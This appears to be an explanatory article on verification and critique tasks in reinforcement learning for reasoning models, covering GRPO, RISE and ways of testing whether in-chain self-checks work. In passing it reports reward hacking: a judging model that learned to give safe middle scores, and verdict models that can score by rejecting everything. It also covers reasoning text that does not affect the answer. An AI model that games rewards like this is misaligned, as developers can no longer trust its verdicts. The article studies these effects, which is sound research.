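# Verification and critique tasks in reinforcement learning for reasoning models

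## Reasoning RL and the tasks that ask a model to check a solution

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it gives an answer. Given the question "What is 17 × 24?", it might write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, add the two, and answer 408. It produces text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one) and draws each token at random from a probability distribution that depends on all the text so far. The same model can therefore produce different chains of thought and different answers when given the same question twice.

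Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning on problems with known answers. The model attempts each problem several times, and each complete attempt, including the chain of thought and the answer, is called a rollout. A program compares each rollout's final answer with the stored one, or runs the code against tests for coding problems, and returns a reward, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The training step then changes the model's weights to make rollouts with high rewards more probable and those with low rewards less probable. This is reasoning RL, which papers usually call reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

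The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. They rewarded the model for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format, but did not score the content of the reasoning. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The model's reasoning grew longer, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more common, in passages that went back over earlier steps. These passages are in-chain checks, meaning checks that a model makes unprompted in its own reasoning while solving a problem. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, cite analyses in which most in-chain checks had little effect on the final answer.

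In solve-only RL, every prompt asks the model for a solution. Some developers add prompts that ask the model to judge a given solution. The training algorithm stays the same.

### How a reward changes the model

The most common algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt the model samples a group of rollouts, and the algorithm scores each rollout against the rest of its group:

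advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage raises the probability of every token in the rollout, and a negative one lowers it. Other terms in the formula limit how much a single step can change the model.

Suppose a prompt shows a solution and asks whether it is correct, and the model samples 8 verdicts, 6 of them right. If a right verdict earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is √(0.75 × 0.25) ≈ 0.433. Each right verdict gets an advantage of (1 − 0.75) / 0.433 ≈ +0.58, and each wrong verdict gets (0 − 0.75) / 0.433 ≈ −1.73. The rarer outcome has the larger advantage per rollout in absolute value, but the positive and negative totals cancel, since 6 × 0.58 equals 2 × 1.73 up to rounding.

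If all 8 verdicts agree, whether right or wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the standard deviation is zero and the formula is undefined. Standard implementations then set the advantage to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains, and the model learns nothing from the reward on that prompt.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that when rewards are 0 or 1, the update from a prompt is a direction pointing from the wrong rollouts towards the right ones, multiplied by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of 8, the multiplier is 0.5 for an even split, 0.43 for a six-two split, 0.33 for a seven-one split, and zero when every rollout gets the same reward. Using a large set of mathematics problems with recorded solve rates, they calculate that 44% of groups of 8 would have identical rewards.

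Unlike solve prompts, verdict prompts have only two possible answers, so a model that guesses at random produces groups with both right and wrong verdicts more than 99% of the time. GRPO can learn from these mixed groups. But if a model always answers "incorrect", all 8 verdicts in a group are right when the solution is wrong, and all 8 are wrong when the solution is correct. Every verdict in a group then gets the same reward, so training on verdict prompts can't change the model's behavior.

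### One wrong solution, five prompts

A short solution to 17 × 24 reads "17 × 20 = 340. 17 × 4 = 58. 340 + 58 = 398." The second step is wrong, because 17 × 4 is 68. This problem can go into a training mix in five ways.

| Task | What the prompt contains | What earns the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Solve prompt | "What is 17 × 24?" | A final answer of 408 |
| Verdict task | The question and the solution ending in 398, then "Is this solution correct? Answer yes or no." | "No" |
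| Critique task | The question and the same solution, then "Explain any error, name the first wrong step, and say whether the solution is correct." | "No"; in some designs also naming step 2, or giving reasons that a grader accepts |
| Correction task | The question and the same solution, then "This solution may contain a mistake. Write a better one." | A final answer of 408 |
| Pairwise comparison | The question, the solution ending in 398 and another ending in 408, then "Score each solution from 1 to 10." | A low score for the first and a high score for the second |

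A model earns a verdict reward when it correctly judges whether the shown solution is right. This reward is easy to compute but carries little information, since a coin flip earns it half the time, while a random number almost never earns the reward on the solve prompt.

A task can ask a model for reasons without rewarding them. The prompt in *Trust, But Verify* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) requests a brief analysis and then a rating: 1 for a correct solution, −0.5 for an incorrect one, and −1 for one without a final answer in the required box. The reward depends only on the rating, so a model that wrote "the error is in step 1" about the solution above and then rated it −0.5 would still receive the full reward. Similarly, in correction tasks the checker evaluates only the new answer, so a model can ignore the solution it was shown, work out 17 × 24 from scratch, and receive the same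 reward as for a careful repair.

*V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest recipe for pairwise comparison, using a model trained on coding problems. The model scores both solutions in a pair, and the scores are mapped onto a scale from 0 to 1. The reward for each solution is one minus the distance between its score and the truth (1 if the code passes its tests, 0 if it fails), or zero if that distance is more than 0.2. The two rewards are then averaged. Scoring the wrong solution 0.1 and the right one 0.9 earns 0.9, while scoring both 0.5 earns nothing. Without the cut-off, scoring both 0.5 would earn 0.5, and the model learned to give these safe middle scores. The team also left out pairs of two wrong solutions, because such pairs can reward the model for writing empty answers that are trivial to reject.

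One argument for comparing solutions in pairs is that scores given in isolation cluster near the top of the scale. On one coding problem where 4 of 16 candidate programs were correct, a model that scored them one by one gave 12 of them full marks. Comparing programs side by side made it easier to tell a slow one from a fast one.

Methods also differ in where they ask for the verdict. *FABSVer* (Pan, Bao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a standalone prompt, which Liu and colleagues use, from a follow-up question in the same conversation. To avoid extra generations, it proposes a third format in which the model writes its reasoning, answer and verdict in a single output. With 1,000 problems, 8 solutions to each and one verdict on each solution, separate prompts double the number of generations from 8,000 to 16,000, while the single-output format adds none. Its reward is 1.0 for a correct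 answer with a correct verdict, 0.5 for a correct answer that the model wrongly rejects, 0.25 for a wrong answer that it rightly rejects, and 0 for a wrong answer that it accepts.

### Where the shown solutions come from

The easiest source of solutions to check is the model in training. During reasoning RL it writes several solutions to every problem, and the checker has already marked them, so the right verdict on each is known. These "on-policy" solutions contain the errors that the model makes now, but they are mostly wrong early in training and mostly right later, so the model can score well by always giving the same verdict. Chen and colleagues correct for this by discarding problems that the model never solves, spreading the sample over many problems, and filling each batch with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions.

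A stored set is simpler to manage, and its makers can balance and label it in advance, but its solutions become less like the current model's as training continues. *DeepSeekMath* gives an early example from training a model to solve problems. Samples from the current model and from the starting model gave similar results at first, but the current model's samples gave clearly better results later. Singh and colleagues ran the equivalent comparison for judging. They trained one model on pairs of its own fresh solutions and another on pairs that the untrained model had written beforehand. The model trained on fresh pairs did better on all three coding benchmarks. However, they measured the accuracy of the program finally selected, so the result doesn't show whether the model improved at judging or at solving.

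The third option is to use solutions from another model. Chen and colleagues describe an earlier method that taught a model, by imitation rather than RL, to reproduce verdicts on other models' outputs. The model's answers became shorter and sometimes slightly less accurate. The source of a solution probably affects how well a model judges it, since Singh and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models tend to accept their own wrong solutions. A good score at catching another model's mistakes could therefore overstate how well a model catches its own.

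### Three places where checking can happen

A model can deal with the earlier slip, 17 × 4 = 58, in three ways. In an in-chain check, it writes the slip while solving, adds "wait, 17 × 4 is 68", and carries on to 408. In a prompted judgement, it is given the finished solution, asked whether 398 is correct, and answers "no". In revision after a judgement, the "no" is already on the page and the model has to produce 408. There are several reasons why these three abilities might not improve together, even though they use the same arithmetic.

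One difference between verdict tasks and in-chain checks is how training assigns credit. A verdict reward acts directly on the judgement, which is the whole output being graded, while a check within a chain of reasoning gets no separate reward. *DeepSeekMath* gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so in a correct solution the sentence "let me double-check" gets the same reinforcement whether the check caught an error or merely repeated the line above. Over enough rollouts, training should neither reinforce nor discourage a useless check on average, but the average over a group of 8 is noisy.

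Training a model to solve problems does not reliably make it better at judging solutions. Chen and colleagues gave three small models 1,000 steps of solve-only RL and then had them judge another model's solutions. Judging accuracy rose from 45.6% to 46.0% in the smallest model, fell from 59.8% to 55.2% in the middle one, and rose from 64.5% to 68.8% in the largest.

It also matters whether the model is asked to check. A prompted judgement starts with a request and a finished text, while a check within a chain of thought has to start without a request, often halfway through an argument. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) isolated part of this difference by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. Across 14 models without reasoning training, the rate of correct answers was on average 64.5% lower when the error was in the model's own reply. Adding "Wait"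 after the error removed most of that gap, so these models often had the knowledge to fix the error but didn't use it.

I̶t would be easy to read too much into that figure.

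## How to tell a working check from checking language

Tsui put an error in every reply in that experiment, so a model that wrote "Wait" always had something to find. In ordinary reasoning, the previous step is usually right, and "Wait" can introduce a real search for an error, a restatement of that step, or a mistaken claim that it is wrong. Telling these apart requires a definition of checking that doesn't depend on wording.

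A check works if its verdict tracks correctness and affects what the model does next. The model must reject wrong steps or answers more often than right ones. After a rejection, it must look for something better, and after an acceptance, it must move on.

Two rates describe the first condition. The catch rate is the share of wrong steps or answers that the model flags as wrong, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right ones it flags. The model's verdicts are uninformative if it accepts everything (0 on both rates), rejects everything (1 on both), or flips a coin (0.5 on both).

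Both conditions concern what a model would do across many cases, so a single transcript rarely shows whether they are met. Suppose a model solving 17 × 24 writes 17 × 4 = 68, adds "let me check: 40 plus 28 is 68", and carries on. The check didn't change the answer, but it still works if the model would have run the same sum after writing 17 × 4 = 58, noticed the mismatch and corrected the line.

A model can also correctly run a check that cannot detect its error. The product of 17 and 24 must end in 8, because 7 × 4 is 28. A model that checks only the last digit would reject 407 but accept 398, although the correct answer is 408. A check's catch rate therefore depends on the mix of errors it is tested on.

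Solving the problem again counts as a check only if the model compares the two answers and acts on a disagreement. If it just adopts the second answer, that answer is no more likely to be right than the first. Even when the model compares them, the check's error rates depend on how well the model solves the problem. If independent second attempts are right 60% of the time, they will disagree with 40% of the model's correct first answers, and the model will pass a wrong answer whenever it repeats the mistake.

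The definition also covers checks that the model doesn't put into words. For example, a model can write 398 on one line and use 408 on the next without comment. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, describe something similar, which they call silent error correction. An internal measure of the model's answer disagrees with the text for several steps and then agrees again, though the text contains no revision. This pattern made up 5.2% of the mismatches they detected between the two.

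### What a check is worth

The effect of checking on accuracy depends on five quantities. Let p be the share of first answers that are right, c the catch rate and f the false-alarm rate. Let r be the chance that the model repairs a wrong answer it has flagged, and k the chance that a right answer survives being flagged. Then:

accuracy after checking = p(1 − f(1 − k)) + (1 − p)cr

The first term is the right answers that stay right, and the second is the wrong answers that the model catches and repairs. The table shows the result for r = 0.4 and k = 0.5.

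| Checker | c | f | Accuracy if p = 0.6 | Accuracy if p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Imperfect but informative | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.875 |
| Coin flip | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.695 |
| Rejects everything | 1 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Perfect | 1 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.94 |

The informative checker raises the weaker solver's accuracy but lowers the stronger one's. Checking raises accuracy only when (1 − p)cr is larger than pf(1 − k). When the solver is right 60% of the time (p = 0.6), the catch rate must be at least 1.9 times the false-alarm rate. At p = 0.9 it must be more than 11 times the false-alarm rate, because there are many more right answers that a false alarm can turn into wrong ones.

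Li and colleagues appended "Wait, let me verify each step..." to finished reasoning and let the models continue, on 40 problems per benchmark. Qwen 3.5 9B's accuracy on a logical-deduction task rose from 27.5% to 77.5%, but Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles, fell from 87.5% to 65.0%. Llama's rise from 0% to 40% on a multiple-choice science test is harder to attribute to checking. Guessing among four options would score about 25%, so a score of zero suggests that the first pass often ended without a usable answer.

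Models sometimes spoil right answers even when nothing prompts them to verify. Qwen Pilot (2026), a team at Alibaba, saw this while training a 32-billion-parameter model with RL and named it the "Oops Moment." The model reaches a right answer, starts a needless round of self-reflection (a false alarm in the formula), and changes the answer to a wrong one.

A more lenient threshold applies if the model can discard a rejected step and try again as often as it likes. Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, prove this for a simplified problem of n steps. At each step the model proposes a right continuation with probability μ. It rejects a right one with probability e₋ and accepts a wrong one with probability e₊, so e₋ is the false-alarm rate and e₊ is one minus the catch rate. Their Theorem 1 assumes an unlimited budget and that none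 of the three probabilities is exactly 0 or 1. Checking then gives at least the accuracy of not checking if and only if

e₋ + e₊ ≤ 1

which is the same as saying that the catch rate is at least the false-alarm rate. At exactly 1 the checks make no difference, and lowering either error always raises accuracy.

The reason is short. On each attempt, the model accepts a right step with probability μ(1 − e₋) and a wrong one with probability (1 − μ)e₊, and otherwise it tries again. The step it finally accepts is therefore right with probability

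μ(1 − e₋) / (μ(1 − e₋) + (1 − μ)e₊)

and this exceeds μ exactly when 1 − e₋ exceeds e₊. With five steps and μ = 0.9, a model that never checks is right 0.9⁵ = 59% of the time. A checker with a catch rate of 0.5 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 raises this to 74%.

The theorem has a weaker condition than the table because it makes a different assumption about what happens after a rejection. In the theorem, the model draws an independent new step, with the same chance of success whether the rejected one was right or wrong. Setting r = k = p in the earlier formula gives p + p(1 − p)(c − f), so any catch rate above the false-alarm rate helps. The table assumes that the model does worse after a rejection than on a first attempt. That seems the safer assumption for language models, which still have the rejected answer and their own doubts about it in their context. Yu, Xia and colleagues also show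 that the limit on false alarms becomes stricter if a rejection is a sign that the model handles this kind of problem badly.

False alarms also require extra attempts. In the five-step example, the informative checker needs 5.8 attempts on average to reach a right answer, while a coin flip needs 10 and doesn't improve accuracy. The team also trained tiny transformers, with 1 to 16 million parameters, on multiplication and Sudoku. The models first learned by imitation to solve problems and to label their own steps right or wrong, and then went through RL that rewarded only the final answer. In multiplication, false alarms became rarer, but the models also accepted more wrong steps. The extra attempts that false alarms require may explain this shift towards accepting everything. In a variant where checking was optional, RL made a model check much more often, but only when the researchers raised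 the randomness of its sampling. RL clearly changed how often a model checked and how readily it accepted steps, without making its verdicts more accurate overall. These models don't use natural language, so the result may not carry over to large ones.

### Counting words

The simplest test of in-chain checks is to count keywords. *The First Impression Problem* (2025), which studies why reasoning models think for too long, uses two English words, "Wait" and "But", as markers of reflection. *Trust, But Verify* also counts keywords for its trained models. Keyword counts do not measure either condition. "But" opens many sentences that check nothing, and a model can recompute 17 × 4 without using any word on the list. A model that wrote "wait" before every line would get a very high score even if it checked nothing.

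Doubts about what checking language shows arose soon after DeepSeek-R1-Zero, when several groups reproduced its training on smaller models and reported the same "aha moment" of self-reflection. In *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*, a pilot study posted in February 2025, Liu, Chen and colleagues examined the models before any RL and found the self-reflective phrases already there. They introduced the term "superficial self-reflection" for passages in which a model rechecks its work without necessarily reaching a correct answer. The same group's *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) later reported the aha moment in DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which Guo and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero. RL may well have made these passages more useful as well as more common, but word counts can't show whether they became more useful.

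### Seeing whether the answer changes

A better test compares the answers before and after a check. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. They used a language model to extract the lines that stated a candidate answer, and human readers judged 94% of 426 sampled extractions correct. The team called the text between two successive candidates a reflection. More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first candidate made up 16.8% to 47.8% of tokens, depending on the model, but added only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points of accuracy.

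Kang and colleagues count a case as confirmatory whenever the model keeps its answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. The 90% figure therefore combines correct judgments with missed errors.

Confirming a right answer is not useless, because a working check should do this and the model can't know in advance which answers need checking. Even an excellent checker will mostly confirm if most answers are right. Suppose 90% of a model's first answers are right, and its check catches 80% of wrong answers and wrongly flags 2% of right ones. The model then flags 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 9.8% of its answers and confirms the other 90.2%. A model that accepts everything confirms 100%, so a confirmation rate above 90% could come from a very good checker or from no checking at all.

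The gain in accuracy is more informative. If a model goes from 80% on its first answers to 82% on its final ones, its reflections have corrected a net tenth of its wrong answers. That isn't much for a third of the tokens, but the model may be unable to solve some of the remaining problems however carefully it checks.

Comparing candidate answers also misses every check made before the first answer, such as rechecking 17 × 4 halfway through. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) covers these earlier checks. It splits the reasoning of four models into steps and uses GPT-5 to label each one. Steps that reflected on the model's own reasoning often made up a third or more of all steps. In Qwen3-8B, about 40% to 58% of these reflective steps rechecked an earlier result, and most of the others reconsidered the approach. About 85% to 95% of the rechecks found no error. That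 share seems to depend on the problems or the labelling, though, because GPT-5 marked about 30% of rechecks as necessary in a separate collection of 10,000.

Long and colleagues then tested whether the rechecks mattered. Whenever a small classifier detected the start of a recheck, the researchers inserted a sentence telling the model that the result needed no further checking. Across five benchmarks, average accuracy fell by 1.4 points in Qwen3-8B, 1.7 in QwQ-32B and 2.5 in a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Some of the single-benchmark changes are small enough to be noise, but accuracy fell in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark. This is probably the best evidence that in-chain checks contribute to accuracy in models without special verification training. It isn't conclusive, because the researchers also assured the model that its result was fine, which could lower accuracy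 by itself.

Many of the checks were still unnecessary. The team compared each new recheck with the 30 most similar ones in its collection and blocked it only if more than 80% of those had been unnecessary. Average accuracy then rose by about half a point in two models and fell by 0.9 points in the third, while the reasoning became 8% to 9% shorter. Both studies also found that models reflected more on easier problems than on harder ones. The formula suggests that they should do the reverse, because on easy problems a model has fewer errors to catch and is more likely to change a right answer to a wrong one.

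*First Try Matters* also examines what a model learns from imitating text that is full of checks. Kang and colleagues took correct solutions containing many reflections and cut them off at the first, second, and so on up to the sixth candidate answer. They then trained two models on each version, keeping the number of training tokens equal. Training on solutions cut at the sixth candidate gave final accuracy 4.05 points higher than training on those cut at the first. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of that gain, and later reflections for only 0.3. But the team kept only solutions that were still right after the cut, including the cut at the first candidate, so the models must have seen very few examples of a wrong answer being caught, and it is unsurprising that they hardly improved at correcting their own.

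### Following the probability of the answer

A model may settle on an answer before it writes the answer down, and some researchers try to detect this from the model's internal state. Li and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts that state into probabilities for the next token, to read off the probability of the correct answer at the end of each reasoning step. They treated the model as committed once this probability passed 0.3, and recorded a mismatch whenever the model was committed but the text had not yet stated the answer, or the reverse. Across nine models and seven benchmarks, commitment and text agreed on 61.9% of steps.

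The largest group of mismatches, 58.0%, were what the team calls confabulated steps, where the probability moved by less than 0.02 from one step to the next. The team examined 1,704 of these steps in 314 solutions to see whether they might contain real verification. The committed answer did not change in any of them, and in 90.1% the probability moved by less than 0.001. The team takes this as evidence of empty continuation, arguing that real verification would sometimes lead to a revision.

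This result is much weaker than it looks because of how the team selected the steps. A step qualified only if the probability barely moved, so the sample could not include a check that found an error and changed the model's answer. The correct answer's probability also averaged 0.851 in these steps, so the model was mostly likely to reach the right answer already, and a working check would not have changed that. Many of the steps may not be checks. Under the paper's definitions, a committed model produces a mismatch only while the text has not yet stated the right answer, so these steps come before that answer and could be ordinary derivation.

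The same paper has better evidence from interventions. In one, the researchers replaced a confabulated step with text of equal length from another problem. Accuracy fell by 0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, while the same replacement at a neighbouring or random step lowered it by about 2 points. So the models made little use of the content of the confabulated steps, although 2 points is not a large effect for the other steps either.

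In another intervention, the researchers cut the reasoning off at a confabulated step and made the model answer at once. Accuracy was 7.8 points higher than after a cut at a random step, but they had chosen the step where the right answer was most probable, which favored that cut. Compared with a cut one or two steps away, the advantage was only 2.8 points. The advantage was clear on tasks such as logical deduction and absent on MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond, where the model has more to compute. The researchers conclude that the cut removes real computation on such tasks.

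The logit lens could also fail to detect a useful check. In one of the paper's examples, a model derives a minimum value of 16 from a standard inequality. The probability of the answer stays at zero through the line with the derivation and jumps to one on the line that states the result. A flat probability can therefore mean that the model has worked something out but isn't yet about to write the answer.

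### Altering or removing part of the reasoning

Changing a step and watching the answer is a more direct way to test whether a model uses it. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, add or subtract up to 3 from the numbers in a step, make the model answer immediately, and record how far its confidence in its original answer moves. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. The score for a step is the average size of the two effects:

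score = ½(|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps altered|)

If altering a step lowers the model's confidence from 0.90 to 0.88 in the first case and from 0.30 to 0.20 in the second, the score is ½(0.02 + 0.10) = 0.06. The second case matters for checks because in the first, the intact earlier steps already support the answer, so even a useful check can look redundant.

The team calls a step decorative if its score is at most 0.005. On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of steps were decorative in Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% in the roughly trillion-parameter Kimi-K2.6, and nearly 30% in Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of the decorative steps were calculations. Some were self-checks, but the percentages cover all reasoning steps, so they don't show what share of self-checks was decorative.

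A low score doesn't always count against a check, either. If the researchers change "17 × 4 is 68" to "17 × 4 is 70" and the model still answers 408, it has correctly ignored a bad check. The score also doesn't measure the direction of the effect, so a check that causes an error can score as high as one that corrects an error. The test measures whether the model uses the check, which is the second condition, but not whether the verdict is accurate.

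Zhao and colleagues also studied cases where the reasoning contained a correct self-check but the model didn't use it. They altered the earlier steps, left the check unchanged, and selected the cases where the model followed the altered numbers and answered wrongly. When they added a vector to the model's internal state while it processed the check, it answered correctly in up to about 51% of these cases, so the model could use the check but didn't by default. Because the team selected cases in which the model had failed, the figure doesn't show how common such failures are.

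None of these interventions compares the same model before and after RL. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) make that comparison in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, though for reasoning as a whole, not checks in particular. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with solve-only RL on 40 separate tasks, mostly puzzles and algorithmic exercises. To measure how much the answer depended on the reasoning, they cut the reasoning off at every token and compared the model's confidence in its answer at that point with its confidence at the end. If the model's confidence is as high after ten tokens as after five hundred, the rest of the text made no difference to the answer.

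This dependence fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks, and on 18 it ended close to zero. The team also asked a second model to work out the answer from the reasoning, with and without the question. On 17 tasks, the two answers agreed less often after training, a sign that the reasoning had become less complete. On tasks where both measures ended low, a model trained to answer without reasoning did about as well. If the answer doesn't depend on the reasoning, no check in that reasoning can meet the second condition, so solve-only RL can't have produced working checks in the text on those tasks. But the team used a small model and tasks that it could often learn to answer directly. Both measures rose reliably on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points, and hard mathematics may be more like those.

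### Planting an error

The test closest to the definition puts an error into a partial solution and lets the model continue without asking it to check. For the running example, a researcher would start the model's reasoning with "17 × 20 = 340. 17 × 4 = 58." A matched control would use the same text with 68 in place of 58. To reach 408 from the first start, the model must catch the error and repair it, which happens with probability cr. To measure catching separately from repair, the researcher has to read the output and see whether the model flagged the 58 before continuing. The control measures how often the model flags a correct line. Without it, a model that flags every line would look like an excellent checker.

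Tsui ran a test of this kind on models without reasoning training, and a later section covers one on models with verification training. Zhao and colleagues did something similar with altered contexts, but they supplied the correct check along with the error. They could see whether the model acted on a check, but not whether it would have written one.

Even in a well-controlled test, a good score at catching planted mistakes, which are often just changed digits, could overstate how well a model catches its own. A good score at catching another model's mistakes could mislead in the same way.

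## Training a model to judge its own fresh solutions

One way around this problem, at least for prompted judgements, is to train a model to judge solutions it has just written. Several groups published such methods in 2025. The models mostly improved much more at judging than at solving, but some judging scores are no better than a model could get by giving the same verdict every time.

### One solution's path through RISE

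Liu and colleagues call their method RISE, short for Reinforcing Reasoning with Self-Verification. Each training step begins like solve-only RL. The model writes 8 solutions to each of 1,024 problems, and a program marks each of the 8,192 solutions as 1 (right), −0.5 (wrong) or −1 (no boxed answer). The model then rates 128 of these solutions on the same scale, writing 8 verdicts on each. Each verdict prompt contains one solution and its problem. The correct rating is the mark the solution already received, and the program marks the verdicts by the same rules.

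Suppose one of the 128 is the solution to 17 × 24 that ends in a boxed 398, which has a mark of −0.5. Given a new prompt containing the problem and this solution, the model writes 8 short analyses, each ending in a rating. Suppose five of the ratings are 1, two are −0.5, and one is not boxed. The two ratings of −0.5 match the solution's mark and earn a reward of 1. The five ratings of 1 earn −0.5, and the unboxed rating earns −1.

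The 8,192 solutions and 1,024 verdicts then go into the same update. Liu and colleagues use Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm than GRPO. PPO trains a second network, called the critic, to predict the reward from the text so far. With the settings used here, a token's advantage is the final reward minus the critic's prediction at that point. If the critic predicts 0.2 when a verdict begins and the verdict receives a reward of 1, the advantage at that point is +0.8. Eight identical verdicts can therefore still change the model, because the critic's prediction usually differs from the reward they all received, whereas GRPO would compare them only with each other and give them all an advantage of zero.

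The team trained three Qwen2.5 base models from Alibaba, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, on 8,523 of the harder problems in MATH. Over 96 training steps, each model wrote about 786,000 solutions and 98,000 verdicts, and the verdicts covered only 1.6% of the solutions. The comparison models were trained with the same settings but without verdict prompts.

### What RISE changed

The team tested the models on five mathematics benchmarks, sampled 8 solutions per problem, and had each model judge its own solutions. The table gives the average accuracy in percent.

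| Model | Solving: before RL | Solve-only RL | RISE | Judging: before RL | Solve-only RL | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 1.1 | 24.0 | 24.4 | 20.2 | 26.8 | 74.5 |
| 3B | 14.1 | 32.5 | 33.5 | 25.3 | 35.8 | 74.3 |
| 7B | 17.5 | 41.7 | 42.9 | 50.5 | 46.6 | 69.2 |

The solving gains over solve-only RL were 0.4, 1.0 and 1.2 points, mostly from one small benchmark. On AMC 2023, a set of 40 contest problems, the 3B model gained 5.0 points and the 7B model 4.6, which is about two problems each. Across the other four benchmarks, the average gain was below 0.3 points for every model size. Gains that small are hard to distinguish from random variation between training runs.

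The judging gains of 47.7, 38.5 and 22.6 points are too large to be luck, but part of them probably comes from learning the rating scale. A verdict counted as right only if it matched the mark exactly, so a model that rejected a wrong solution with 0 or −1 instead of −0.5 got no credit. The solve-only models had never trained on this prompt, and the smallest was right on just 5.0% of its AIME 2024 verdicts. Choosing at random between 1 and −0.5 would have scored about 50%. On the hardest benchmarks, a model could also score very well by rejecting everything (see the next section).

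During training, the model improved faster at judging solutions than at solving problems. Liu and colleagues connect this to the idea that checking a solution is easier than producing one. That may be true, but ratings are also much easier to guess than solutions.

Liu and colleagues also compared the RISE models with outside judges, this time counting any rejection of a wrong solution as correct. On their own solutions, the RISE models were more accurate judges than GPT-4o and Math-Shepherd-7B, a model that other researchers had trained only to score solutions. For NeurIPS 2025, Liu and colleagues added newer Qwen3 models trained on about 10,000 problems from another dataset, and again reported gains in both solving and judging.

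### More verdicts and older solutions

In the main experiment, the number of verdict prompts was 12.5% of the number of solve prompts. Liu and colleagues also tried 0%, 25%, 50% and 100%. Judging accuracy rose with each increase. Solving accuracy rose, fell slightly and rose again, which looks more like noise than an effect of the extra verdicts.

Another experiment replaced the fresh solutions in the verdict prompts with stored ones from the final step of the solve-only model, keeping the share of verdicts and the batch size the same. The resulting models solved problems about as well as the RISE models but were clearly worse at judging their own solutions. So the benefit of fresh solutions was in judging, which the comparison by Singh and colleagues couldn't show. However, the stored solutions differed in more than freshness, because they came from a fully trained model. For much of the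 run, they must have contained fewer errors than the current model's own solutions, and perhaps different ones.

### Asking for the verdict in the same conversation

In *Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) ask for the verdict in a second turn. The model sees the problem as the user's message and the solution as its own reply, and the user then asks it to verify the solution step by step and finish with yes or no. RISE instead puts the solution in the user's message. Tsui found that models often fail to correct errors in their own replies, which suggests that the second-turn format is harder. That format is also closer to what a model has to do when it checks itself, though the check still doesn't happen within the original chain of thought. If the model writes long reasoning, the team deletes the chain of thought first and shows only the final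 write-up.

The team used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned to write long reasoning by imitating DeepSeek-R1. Each training step used 128 prompts, with 8 outputs per prompt. The prompts came from a pool of problems and recent solutions, so every verdict prompt replaced a solve prompt. The pool kept solutions for 60 steps. Keeping them longer made judging slightly less accurate late in training, and keeping them for only 20 steps made training less stable, but the differences were small. Solutions a few dozen steps old therefore seem fresh enough, even though RISE did worse with solutions from a different training run.

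The team reports that a reward of 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one worked poorly because correct solutions soon dominated the pool. They therefore weighted the reward by how surprising the solution's outcome was. The reward for accepting a correct solution is twice the fraction of solutions to that problem that are wrong, and the reward for rejecting a wrong one is twice the fraction that are correct. If 6 of 8 solutions to 17 × 24 are correct, accepting a correct one earns 2 × 2/8 = 0.5, and rejecting a wrong one earns 2 × 6/8 = 1.5.

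GRPO, as the paper defines it, should cancel most of this weighting. All 8 verdicts in a group are about the same solution, so every right verdict gets the same reward and every wrong one gets 0. Dividing by the standard deviation then removes the effect of the reward's size. With 6 right verdicts out of 8, the advantages are +0.58 for right verdicts and −1.73 for wrong ones, whether the reward for a right verdict is 0.5, 1 or 1.5.

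When the model solved a problem every time or never, the weight is zero, so all verdicts on those solutions earn 0 and the model learns nothing about judging from those prompts. The weighting can also matter in the 7B run because the team subtracted 0.5 from any output that contained code and from any verdict given without reasoning, and these penalties stay the same size when the weight changes. In the team's tests, the weighted reward clearly improved judging in the 7B model and did much less for the 1.5B model, which had no such penalties.

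The solving results are better than those of RISE, at least for the smaller model. The 1.5B model averaged 56.6% over five benchmarks, compared with 52.9% for solve-only RL. It improved on four of the five and tied on MATH500, a set of 500 MATH problems, so the gain does not come from a single benchmark. The 7B model averaged 43.8%, compared with 43.0%, and lost 1.75 points on AMC 2023.

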